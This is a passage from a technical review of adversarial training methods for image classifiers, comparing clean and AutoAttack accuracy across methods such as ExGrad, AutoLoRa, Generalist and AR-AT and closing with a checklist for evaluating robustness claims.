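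The advantage over equal weights also disappears under a stronger attack. With the perturbation's Euclidean length limited to 0.5, the conflict-aware network scored 67.00% under ordinary AutoPGD, almost 15 points more than the equally weighted network. Under targeted AutoPGD, the conflict-aware network scored 53.56% and the equally weighted one 53.27%. When the limit was 1, the conflict-aware network was 1.5 points behind.

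Xue and colleagues tested for masked gradients with Square Attack, but the version they used was evidently too weak to rule them out. Their networks did better than the baselines, though a network trained only on clean images still scored 70.30%. When Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generalist*, ran Square Attack on a normally trained ResNet-18 at 8/255, its accuracy fell to 0.00%.

Another complication is that they turned off the running averages in batch normalization. If the network then normalizes each test image with the statistics of its batch, its prediction for that image depends on the other images in the batch.

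The AutoAttack figures come from an appendix that compares attacks used in training and doesn't include the equally weighted sum. In Wang and Wang's own experiments, a ResNet-18 trained with equal weights reached 87.84% clean and 40.06% AutoAttack accuracy, both higher than the conflict-aware network's figures. The training settings differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no reason to think that the new rule beats a fixed weight. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9 increased clean accuracy by 3.5 points to 90.09% but cut AutoAttack accuracy to 24.72%, a large loss for that gain.

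The case for the method may be stronger in fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues adapted robustly pretrained transformers to photographs of birds and dogs by training small inserted modules, and they report better trade-offs than with fixed loss weights. In the 2025 version, they recommend the method mainly for fine-tuning large models because of the overhead of handling two gradients, although they state earlier in the same paper that it adds no training time or computing resources.

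### Coefficients chosen by trial steps

ExGrad, from Ye and colleagues, selects the update by its measured effect on adversarial margins instead of by angles. Its baseline is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains on adversarial images after a small worst-case change to the weights. For each batch, ExGrad does the following:

1. Attack the images, then find the small weight change that raises the loss on the attacked images most.
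2. Compute the gradients for clean images, for adversarial images, and for adversarial images with the changed weights. Undo the weight change.
3. Take a trial step against each gradient in turn and record how the margins of the adversarial images respond, as described earlier.
4. Choose the three coefficients that give the best predicted margins.
5. Update the weights once with the resulting combination.

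The three coefficients may be negative, but they must add up to 1, and their Euclidean length can't exceed a radius $R$. The quality of a combination is the average of $\log \sigma(r)$ over the batch, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r$ is an image's predicted margin scaled by the spread of its class scores. This puts most weight on images with small or negative margins. The problem is concave in the coefficients, so a simple solver finds the best combination for the predicted margins, though the real margins after the update may differ.

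The solver soon starts to subtract the clean gradient. With $R = 0.8$, its coefficient was negative in 58.4% of batches in the first epoch, and the share quickly approached 100%. The constraints limit how far this can go. The coefficient of the clean gradient is lowest when the other two are equal, which gives

$$\beta_{\text{clean}} \ge \frac{1 - \sqrt{6R^2 - 2}}{3}$$

The lowest clean-gradient coefficient the solver can choose is about −0.12 for $R = 0.8$, −0.33 for $R = 1$ and −0.53 for $R = 1.2$. At $R = 1$, the average coefficients at the selected checkpoints were −0.326 for the clean gradient, 0.601 for the adversarial one and 0.725 for the weight-perturbed one. So the solver subtracted almost as much of the clean gradient as it could. Subtracting more would evidently have kept improving the margins on the training batch, but the user-set radius prevented it.

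In the linear classifier from earlier, subtracting the clean gradient amounts to training against a stronger attacker, which would explain why clean accuracy falls as $R$ grows. Mixing the clean and adversarial losses there had roughly the effect of reducing the budget to $a\varepsilon$, where $a$ is the weight of the adversarial loss. Coefficients of −1/3 on the clean loss and 4/3 on the adversarial loss correspond to $a = 4/3$. If $q = q'$, the update is exactly the adversarial update for a budget of $\tfrac{4}{3}\varepsilon$, or 0.4 instead of 0.3. If $q'$ is larger, the effective budget lies between $\varepsilon$ and $\tfrac{4}{3}\varepsilon$.

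As noted earlier, the full update usually still lowers the clean loss, because the two adversarial gradients do. Its projection onto the clean gradient shows how much each part contributes:

$$p_{\text{clean}} = \beta_{\text{clean}} + \beta_{\text{adv}}\frac{g_{\text{adv}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}}{\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^2} + \beta_{\text{awp}}\frac{g_{\text{awp}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}}{\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^2}$$

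Over the last 50 epochs, this averaged 0.732 for $R = 0.8$, 0.270 for $R = 1$ and 0.145 for $R = 1.2$. With the average coefficients for $R = 1$, a value of 0.270 requires the two fractions to be about 0.45 each, so a small step against either adversarial gradient would lower the clean loss nearly half as much as a step against the clean gradient. Subtracting a third of the clean gradient makes the clean loss fall more slowly but does not make it rise.

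The main results are for a Wide ResNet (WRN-28-4), averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | ExGrad, $R = 0.8$ | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | ExGrad, $R = 1.2$ | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 53.96% | 31.28% | 25.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | ExGrad, $R = 0.8$ | 57.80% | 32.71% | 27.53% |

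On CIFAR-100, ExGrad gains 3.84 points of clean accuracy and 1.75 points under AutoAttack, both far more than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, ExGrad with the smallest radius raises clean accuracy by about one point and hardly changes robustness. With the largest radius, it gains 2.75 points under PGD but loses 1.11 under AutoAttack and 2.85 on clean images.

This pattern arises because ExGrad's trial steps measure margins on images that PGD produced, so a large radius gives the solver more freedom to fit that particular attack. Ye and colleagues suggest measuring margins under several attacks. For every method, they also selected each run's checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test set, which favors PGD accuracy over AutoAttack accuracy.

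AWP is a weak baseline on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Under AutoAttack, ExGrad with $R = 0.8$ beats AWP by 2.15 points but plain adversarial training by only 0.55, and its clean accuracy is 2.3 points lower than that of plain adversarial training.

Fixed coefficients give most of the PGD gain without the trial steps. On CIFAR-10 with $R = 1$, using the average coefficients throughout training gave 58.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 58.95% when the solver chose them for each batch. Without the clean gradient, the best combination of the other two gradients gave 56.44%. A fixed sum with a negative clean weight is therefore an alternative that takes less computation, but Ye and colleagues don't report its AutoAttack accuracy. The full method did slightly worse than AWP under AutoAttack at this radius.

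### A low-rank branch for the clean loss

AutoLoRa avoids combining the gradients in most of the network. Xu and colleagues designed it for robust fine-tuning, where the usual TRADES-like loss sends both the clean and the adversarial gradient into the pretrained feature extractor. AutoLoRa adds a low-rank branch, a pair of thin matrices $B$ and $A$ whose product has the same shape as the pretrained weights $W$. Clean images go through the weights $\mathrm{sg}(W) + BA$, and adversarial images through $W$. With $c$ for the clean path and $r$ for the robust one, the loss is

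$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(c(x), y\big) + (1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(r(x'), y\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(r(x'), c(x)\big)$$

This applies stop-gradient to the weights instead of the representations. The clean path uses the current values of $W$ but can't change them, so only the adversarial path updates the feature extractor. The branch isn't needed after training, so the finished network is the same size as before.

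The separation isn't complete. Both paths share the final classifier, which receives gradients from both the clean and the adversarial loss. As written, the divergence term also sends a gradient into the branch, pulling the clean predictions toward the adversarial ones. LBGAT's separate clean network receives a similar gradient, though the branch here has less than 5% as many weights as the feature extractor.

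The weights in the loss change automatically with the clean path's accuracy on clean training images. If it classifies a share $s$ of them correctly, then $\lambda_1 = 1 - s$ and $\lambda_2 = 6s$. At 90% accuracy, the clean loss has a weight of 0.1, the adversarial loss 0.9 and the divergence 5.4. AR-AT weights its two classification losses by the same rule.

Xu and colleagues tested AutoLoRa on six datasets with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, both adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. TWINS, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, uses two sets of normalization statistics, one frozen at its pretrained values. The table gives the ResNet-18 results.

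| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robust fine-tuning | 81.51% | 47.52% | 58.55% | 24.07% |
| TWINS | 85.27% | 47.89% | 63.03% | 25.45% |
| AutoLoRa | 84.20% | 48.95% | 62.10% | 27.48% |

AutoLoRa had the highest AutoAttack accuracy in all twelve combinations of dataset and network, beating TWINS by 0.3 to 3 points. Its clean accuracy was lower than that of TWINS in nine of the twelve, usually by a point or less. Its gains were similar under PGD and AutoAttack, unlike those of the conflict-aware update, so there is no sign that masked gradients inflate them.

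These gains may not come from the separation, because AutoLoRa also makes other changes to standard robust fine-tuning. It adds an adversarial classification loss, adjusts the loss weights and halves the learning rate when validation results stall. Xu and colleagues applied the learning-rate rule to TWINS, and it didn't improve robust accuracy on any of the four datasets they tried. They didn't test the other two changes without the branch. A run with the same loss and schedule, but with clean gradients flowing into $W$, would isolate the effect of the separation.

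The method also depends on robust pretraining. On the texture dataset, AutoLoRa reached 27.34% PGD accuracy from a network pretrained with a budget of 4/255, but only 9.63% from one with ordinary pretraining. Clean accuracy fell too, from 48.72% to 26.54%.

In the AutoLoRa paper of October 2023, Xu and colleagues reported diverging clean and adversarial gradients. A year later, Xue and colleagues called their own paper the first to observe gradient conflict between the clean and adversarial losses, and they kept the claim in 2025. That claim holds at most in a narrow sense, because the adversarial objective that Xu and colleagues measured was a divergence penalty, not a classification loss.

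### Averaging separately trained networks

Generalist goes further and gives each loss a complete network. Wang and Wang train a clean learner on clean images and a robust learner, with the same architecture, on adversarial ones. Neither learner's gradients reach the other. A third set of weights, $\theta_g$, is a running average of the two learners and becomes the finished classifier. After every training step,

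$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\rho\,\theta_{\text{robust}} + (1-\rho)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the robust learner's share. From epoch 75 of 120 onward, both learners restart from $\theta_g$ every five epochs. This differs from LBGAT and similar teacher methods, which match the outputs of two networks but never mix their weights.

The best schedule for $\rho$ was to keep it at 1 until epoch 80 and then lower it steadily to 0 by epoch 120. Until epoch 80, $\theta_g$ therefore contains only the robust learner. Both learners first restart from $\theta_g$ at epoch 75, which discards everything the clean learner has learned so far. With this schedule, Generalist is in effect ordinary adversarial training for 75 epochs, followed by short, separate stretches of clean and adversarial training from a common starting point.

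Mixing weights also has more in common with mixing losses than it seems. If both learners start at $\theta$ and take one step of size $\eta$, their weighted average is

$$\rho\,(\theta - \eta g_a) + (1-\rho)(\theta - \eta g_c) = \theta - \eta\,\big(\rho g_a + (1-\rho) g_c\big)$$

which is exactly the result of one step on a weighted sum of the losses. Opposing movements cancel in the average just as opposing gradients cancel in the sum. A difference can arise only because the learners take many steps before they restart, so that each computes its gradients at its own weights, and because each can have its own learning rate and optimizer.

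| Training on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 AutoAttack | Wide ResNet clean | Wide ResNet AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 46.11% |
| Equally weighted losses | 87.84% | 40.06% | 89.27% | 44.81% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 83.91% | 48.20% | 85.11% | 52.19% |
| Generalist | 89.09% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 52.91% |

Weighting the clean and adversarial losses equally raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness. On ResNet-18, Generalist improves on adversarial training by 4.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.7 points in robustness. TRADES is still about two points more robust than Generalist on that network, but its clean accuracy is five points lower. When Wang and Wang tuned TRADES to reach 89.91% clean accuracy, it scored only 30.20% under AutoPGD, compared with 46.12% for Generalist. On CIFAR-100, Generalist's gains were smaller, at 2.9 points in clean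 accuracy and almost none under AutoAttack.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the separation. Averaging weights over training is known to improve both clean and robust accuracy, and $\theta_g$ is such an average. A fair baseline would average the weights of a jointly trained network in the same way. The learning rates also matter a lot. Raising the robust learner's rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 46.37% to 41.86%, while lowering the clean learner's rate to 0.01 raised AutoAttack accuracy to 48.03%, with 88.40% clean accuracy. Being able to tune the two rates separately may be the method's main practical advantage, and it doesn't require the gradients to conflict.

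Wang and Wang prove that the combined network's expected error falls as the two learners improve, but the proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the weights. For a convex function, the loss at the average of two points is never higher than the average of the losses at those points. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, and the average of two good networks can be useless if their weights are far apart. The regular restarts reduce this risk by keeping the two learners' weights close.

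*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) makes this dependence explicit by bounding how much the combined network's loss can change when one training example is replaced. The bound includes the learners' own sensitivities and a term that grows with their squared distance from the previous shared weights. But in the paper's experiments, restarting every epoch lowered clean accuracy because the learners had no time to specialize, and an interval of five epochs worked best.

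They also add a third learner, trained on attacks that limit the perturbation's Euclidean length to 128/255. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this raised AutoAttack accuracy under the Euclidean limit from 58.11% to 63.40%. Under the usual per-pixel limit, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 46.07% to 43.23%, below that of plain adversarial training, and clean accuracy fell by a point to 88.03%. Separate learners don't remove the competition between goals, because the finished classifier still has a single set of weights.

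On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with two learners reached 65.48% clean accuracy and 35.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 64.02% and 34.96% for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues tested on 5,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and repeated runs are needed to confirm such small improvements.

### Costs and assumptions

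None of these methods makes the finished classifier larger or slower. They differ in their training requirements and in the assumptions they rely on.

| Method | Computation | Memory during training | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-aware update | A separate backward pass for each loss | A second gradient as large as the network | Clean accuracy has priority |
| ExGrad | 1.45 times the epoch time of AWP and 1.72 times that of adversarial training | 24 MiB, or 2%, more than AWP | Margins under PGD predict robustness to other attacks |
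| AutoLoRa | An extra pass for clean images through the branch | Less than 5% more trainable weights | A robustly pretrained network is available |
| Generalist | 397 minutes for a full run, compared with 414 for TRADES | Three sets of weights | The learners stay close enough to average |
| Generalist++ with three learners | Two different attacks on every batch | Four sets of weights | The training attacks cover the kinds that matter |

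## Judging the effect on clean and robust accuracy

On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, AR-AT has higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than several rivals. That alone doesn't show an improvement, because changing the settings of almost any method can raise one accuracy and lower the other. A fairer test is to tune the methods until they are equally robust and then compare their clean accuracy. On this test, AR-AT's clean accuracy is about two points higher than that of TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). The gain is probably real, but larger networks and extra data have raised both clean and robust accuracy by much more.

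### Comparing methods at equal robustness

Changing the penalty weight in TRADES only selects a point on its trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. Changing the budget of the training attack has a similar effect in other methods. Training at several values of the weight or budget traces the curve, and a better method has higher clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy.

A single measurement of clean and robust accuracy for each of two models is enough to show which is better if one model leads on both measures, but not if each leads on one. Ye and colleagues' results for a small Wide ResNet (WRN-28-4) on CIFAR-10, reported as means and standard deviations over repeated runs, include an example of the second case.

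| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 3 | 84.94 ± 1.84% | 47.51 ± 0.33% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.21 ± 0.67% | 49.53 ± 0.05% |
| TRADES, weight 9 | 82.40 ± 0.30% | 49.88 ± 0.16% |
| AWP | 82.62 ± 0.34% | 51.07 ± 0.11% |

Compared with TRADES at a weight of 3, AWP loses 2.3 points of clean accuracy and gains 3.6 points of robust accuracy, which could be an ordinary trade-off. Compared with TRADES at a weight of 9, it has about the same clean accuracy and is 1.2 points more robust, so AWP is better at that level of clean accuracy. The table also shows why repeated runs matter, since the clean accuracy of TRADES at a weight of 3 varied so much between runs that its lead over a weight of 6 could be chance.

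Two methods rarely reach exactly the same AutoAttack accuracy, so the comparison usually needs interpolation. If two neighboring settings of a method give clean accuracies $C_1$ and $C_2$ and robust accuracies $R_1$ and $R_2$, its estimated clean accuracy at a robust accuracy $R$ between them is

$$C(R) = C_1 + \frac{R - R_1}{R_2 - R_1}\,(C_2 - C_1)$$

Outside the range of settings that someone has actually trained, the estimate becomes a guess.

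### AR-AT against its rivals

Waseda and colleagues trained AR-AT and LBGAT five times each and report the spread. The other rows below give single figures without a spread, and the ARREST figures come from the ARREST paper. All results are for WRN-34-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
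| TRADES | 84.33% | 51.75% | 57.61% | 26.88% |
| LBGAT | 88.19 ± 0.11% | 52.56 ± 0.34% | 68.17 ± 0.56% | 26.92 ± 0.32% |
| ARREST | 90.24% | 50.20% | 73.05% | 24.32% |
| AR-AT | 90.89 ± 0.22% | 50.77 ± 0.50% | 72.51 ± 0.51% | 24.18 ± 0.46% |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 90.06 ± 0.08% | 54.03 ± 0.31% | 72.37 ± 0.13% | 27.31 ± 0.13% |

On CIFAR-10, AR-AT is 2.7 points more accurate than LBGAT on clean images and 1.8 points less robust. Both differences are too large to come from variation between runs, so one pair of clean and robust accuracies for each method doesn't show which is better. The same is true on CIFAR-100, where AR-AT's clean accuracy is 4.3 points higher and its robust accuracy is 2.7 points lower. ARREST is almost level with AR-AT, slightly behind on CIFAR-10 and slightly ahead on CIFAR-100.

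On ResNet-18, AR-AT and LBGAT are about equally robust, so their clean accuracies can be compared directly. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 49.02 ± 0.47% for AR-AT and 48.85 ± 0.46% for LBGAT, while clean accuracy was 87.82 ± 0.19% and 85.00 ± 0.47%, respectively. AR-AT gained 2.8 points of clean accuracy over LBGAT with no measurable loss of robustness. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 1.6 points, again with nearly equal robustness.

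Imagenette, a set of larger photographs (160 × 160 pixels) in ten easily distinguished classes, provides another comparison between methods with similar robust accuracy. AR-AT reached 88.66% clean and 59.28% AutoAttack accuracy. MART, a relative of TRADES that concentrates its penalty on images the network gets wrong, reached 84.07% and 59.89%. With 3,925 test images, each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the two are about equally robust, and AR-AT is 4.6 points more accurate on clean images. LBGAT did worse than plain adversarial training on both measures. However, Waseda and colleagues had to cut its learning rate to a tenth to keep its gradients from exploding, so this result is weak evidence of how well LBGAT can perform.

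Averaging the weights over training, as in the last row of the table, lowered AR-AT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 points and raised its robust accuracy by 3.3 points. With averaging, AR-AT beats LBGAT on both measures and both datasets, but the comparison is uneven because LBGAT's weights weren't averaged. Averaging also helps other methods, such as NuAT2 from 2021. When its developers averaged its weights, its clean accuracy rose from 84.76% to 86.32% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 51.27% to 54.76%. AR-AT with averaging has 3.7 points more clean accuracy than that version and 0.7 points less robust accuracy.

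Some methods are clearly more robust than AR-AT. With the same network, a combination of TRADES, AWP and randomized weights reached 86.10% clean and 57.10% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 64.71% and 30.20% on CIFAR-100. It is a better choice than AR-AT for anyone who needs the highest robustness at this network size without extra data.

### Why the sum can mislead

Waseda and colleagues rank methods by the sum of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. The sum weights clean and robust accuracy equally, and it can change a lot when a model only moves along its own trade-off curve between the two. In the original TRADES experiments described earlier, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 1 increased the sum of clean and PGD accuracy from 117.8 to 131.7 with the same method.

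An undefended network can also have a high sum of clean and robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the clean accuracies of ordinary networks to show how much robust training lowers them. An ordinary PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, reaches 72.92% on CIFAR-100. Even with zero robust accuracy, its sum would be only 2.4 points below the 75.32 that Waseda and colleagues report for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

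This matters most for methods that favor clean accuracy. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares methods that reduce the compute needed for adversarial training and finds that those with the highest clean accuracy have some of the lowest AutoAttack scores. On CIFAR-100, SSAT reached 66.79% clean and 18.83% robust accuracy, while GAT reached 65.52% and 22.06%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SSAT reached 59.82% clean accuracy but only 11.94% robust accuracy.

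Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, use two other scores. One is the mean, which is half the sum and so gives the same ranking. The other is the harmonic mean of clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$:

$$H = \frac{2CR}{C + R}$$

The harmonic mean $H$ of clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$ is low if either is low, so an undefended network scores zero. But differentiating $H$ shows that a small gain in robust accuracy raises it $(C/R)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in clean accuracy. That is 3.2 times as much for a model with 90% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and nine times as much for one with 72% and 24%.

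The choice of score decides several of the comparisons above. All six models are WRN-34-10.

| Dataset | Training | Sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AR-AT | 141.7 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LBGAT | 140.8 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | AR-AT with weight averaging | 144.1 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, AWP and randomized weights | 143.2 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | AR-AT | 96.7 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LBGAT | 95.1 | 38.6 |

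In each pair, AR-AT scores higher by the sum and lower by the harmonic mean. The right relative weight for clean and robust accuracy depends on how often a classifier will face attacks and how much damage they would do, so neither score is the correct one. Bunzel avoids choosing a weighting by reporting the loss of clean accuracy and the robust accuracy side by side, arguing that the trade-off has two dimensions.

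### The budget sweep

Waseda and colleagues also trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 using AR-AT with a slightly larger attack budget, and compared it with TRADES plus AWP at several budgets. The test attack always had a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with AWP | 4/255 | 89.36% | 50.67% |
| TRADES with AWP | 5/255 | 87.76% | 52.63% |
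| TRADES with AWP | 6/255 | 86.79% | 53.92% |
| TRADES with AWP | 8/255 | 84.88% | 55.35% |
| LBGAT | 8/255 | 88.28% | 52.49% |
| AR-AT | 8/255 | 90.81% | 51.19% |
| AR-AT | 9/255 | 89.83% | 52.60% |

At the default perturbation budget, TRADES with AWP has 5.9 points less clean accuracy than AR-AT but 4.2 points more robust accuracy, which makes the two hard to compare. They are about equally robust when TRADES with AWP is trained at 5/255 (52.63%) and AR-AT at 9/255 (52.60%), and AR-AT then has 2.1 points more clean accuracy. AR-AT also has 1.6 points more clean accuracy than LBGAT at nearly the same robustness, although the sweep includes only one result for LBGAT.

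AR-AT at its default budget has a robust accuracy of 51.19%, between those of TRADES with AWP at 4/255 and 5/255. Interpolating between these two budgets gives TRADES with AWP a clean accuracy of 88.9% at the same robust accuracy, 1.9 points lower than AR-AT's. AR-AT's lead is therefore similar at both places where the curves overlap.

These are single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead of this size. The standard deviation of AR-AT's AutoAttack accuracy is about 0.5 points. On this part of the TRADES curve, a 0.5-point error would shift the matched clean accuracy by about 0.4 points.

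The sum of clean and robust accuracy works better here than in the earlier examples. For TRADES with AWP, it stays between 140.0 and 140.7 at all four budgets, because in this range giving up a point of clean accuracy adds about a point of robustness. AR-AT's sums of 142.0 and 142.4 are about two points higher, as in the matched comparison. The sum is informative if the competing method trades clean for robust accuracy at close to one for one, but checking this requires the sweep.

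The paper has no such sweep for the strongest rivals. As a rough guess, suppose that the combination of TRADES, AWP and randomized weights would trade robustness for clean accuracy at the same rate as TRADES with AWP. Giving up 3.1 points of robustness to match AR-AT with weight averaging would then raise the combination's clean accuracy from 86.1% to about 89.3%, and AR-AT would lead by less than a point. AR-AT's advantage over the best methods of this size may therefore be smaller than its advantage over TRADES with AWP. Training the combination at 5/255 or 6/255 would test this.

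### Baselines and independent tests

All the AR-AT figures above come from Waseda and colleagues, and later comparisons offer little independent evidence. Wang and colleagues test their *Robust Alignment* method against four standard baselines and 14 other methods for improving the trade-off, but not against AR-AT. Ye and colleagues compare ExGrad with plain adversarial training, TRADES and AWP, and also omit AR-AT.

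However, these papers do allow a check on the baselines. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

| Baseline | Network and dataset | AR-AT paper | Other paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.77% / 42.42% | 82.92% / 46.74% (Wang and colleagues) |
| Adversarial training | WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.06% / 46.26% | 85.74% / 51.84% (Ye and colleagues) |
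| Adversarial training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 55.82% / 19.50% | 56.56% / 25.02% (Wang and colleagues) |
| TRADES | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.25% / 48.54% | 79.67% / 47.62% (Wang and colleagues) |
| MART | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.15% / 47.83% | 77.93% / 46.70% (Wang and colleagues) |

The TRADES and MART baselines in the AR-AT paper are strong, with higher clean and robust accuracy than in the other paper. Its LBGAT baseline also looks sound, since *AdaGAT* (2025) reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 52.23% for LBGAT with the same network on CIFAR-10, close to the 52.56% that Waseda and colleagues measured.

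Plain adversarial training is the exception, with robust accuracy four to six points lower in the AR-AT paper than in the other papers and similar clean accuracy. The choice of checkpoint could explain this gap. Robust accuracy on test images often falls after the learning rate is lowered, an effect called robust overfitting. Wang et al. and Ye et al. both report the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy, which avoids most of that decline.

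The weak baseline makes AR-AT's gain over ordinary adversarial training look larger than it probably is. On ResNet-18, AR-AT is 6.6 points more robust than the baseline in its own paper, but only 2.3 points more robust than Wang and colleagues' baseline. On WRN-34-10, the network that Ye and colleagues trained with ordinary adversarial training is a point more robust than AR-AT without weight averaging. AR-AT's clean accuracy is still about five points higher in both cases. If Waseda and colleagues also used late checkpoints for AR-AT, its robustness might improve with better-chosen checkpoints.

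Replication by another group would help because results for the same method can differ widely. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) reports 88.10% clean and 45.99% AutoAttack accuracy for Generalist on CIFAR-10, close to the original figures for ResNet-18. But for LBGAT on CIFAR-100 it reports 51.24% and 20.22%, while Waseda and colleagues measured 65.87% and 23.19% with ResNet-18. A different network or teacher could explain part of that gap.

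The AR-AT experiments also use only convolutional networks and, except for Imagenette, small images. In a test on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited by Euclidean length, AR-AT beat plain adversarial training by 3.2 points of clean accuracy and 2.3 points of robustness, but the baseline used PreActResNet-18 and AR-AT used ResNet-18. Many of the wider comparisons use figures copied from other papers, whose training schedules may differ.

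The paper reports no spread for its ablations. If single ablation runs vary as much as runs of the finished method, a difference of less than a percentage point in AutoAttack accuracy between two of them is weak evidence that one is more robust, and most of the stop-gradient's effects on robustness are that small. Even in the main results, the paper lists an AR-AT model with 90.81% clean accuracy twice, once with 50.77% AutoAttack accuracy and once with 51.19%, without explaining the difference.

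### The contribution of larger models and more data

The best public models are far more robust than any of those above. Bunzel's analysis covers the 98 models that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust, a WideResNet-94-16 with a technique called MeanSparse, has 93.6% clean and 75.28% AutoAttack accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 3.5 points higher than that of AR-AT with weight averaging, and its robust accuracy is 21 points higher.

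Most of that gap reflects scale. The leading model's network is almost three times as deep as WRN-34-10 and 1.6 times as wide. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness depends on model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic training images. They used the results to choose more efficient combinations of the three, and their best model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record.

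Smaller experiments help separate the contributions. When Wang and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with WRN-28-10 in plain adversarial training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 4.6 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 4.2. In the self-training experiment described earlier, adding half a million unlabeled images to TRADES raised clean accuracy by 5.7 points and accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack by 7.7. In a matched comparison, AR-AT gained about two points of clean accuracy over TRADES with AWP, and robustness did not change.

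A better loss is still useful because it doesn't make the finished classifier larger or require extra images. It is unclear whether its benefit would hold at larger scale. The gains from extra data and a better loss might add up, or they might overlap because both address the same weakness. Waseda and colleagues trained only on the standard datasets, so we can't tell from their results which is true.

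Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will grow slowly with scale and level off at about 90%. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks within the perturbation budget change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. A robust accuracy of 100% is therefore not a sensible target at this budget.

Clean accuracy also remains below that of ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's analysis average 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. AR-AT has a smaller gap of 5.2 points on ResNet-18, with 87.82% against 93.02% for ordinary training. The most robust model on the list is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier of any architecture, which reaches 99.5%.

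### A checklist for new claims

1. Compare clean accuracy at equal AutoAttack accuracy, using several settings of both methods. With only one setting for each, a gain on both measures is good evidence, but a gain on one and a loss on the other may be a move along the old curve.
2. Recalculate any sum or mean as two separate accuracies. If the ranking changes when the harmonic mean replaces the sum, neither score settles the question.
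3. Look up the baselines in other papers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain adversarial training should reach an AutoAttack accuracy of about 47% with ResNet-18 and 51% or 52% with a Wide ResNet of the usual size.
4. Check that both methods had the same network, training data, number of epochs, weight averaging and rule for choosing a checkpoint. Weight averaging alone can add three points of robustness.
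5. Look for repeated runs. Between two single runs, ignore differences of less than about one point in AutoAttack accuracy.
6. Compare PGD with AutoAttack. A gap of three to five points is normal for the methods here, and a much larger one calls for adaptive attacks. RobustBench welcomes such attacks as a complement to its standard evaluation, especially where AutoAttack itself signals that it may be overestimating robustness.
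7. Ask for the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, which shows how much accuracy the defense still costs.
8. Prefer results that another group has reproduced. If the trained weights are public, anyone can run AutoAttack on them with the RobustBench software, which takes only a few lines of code.
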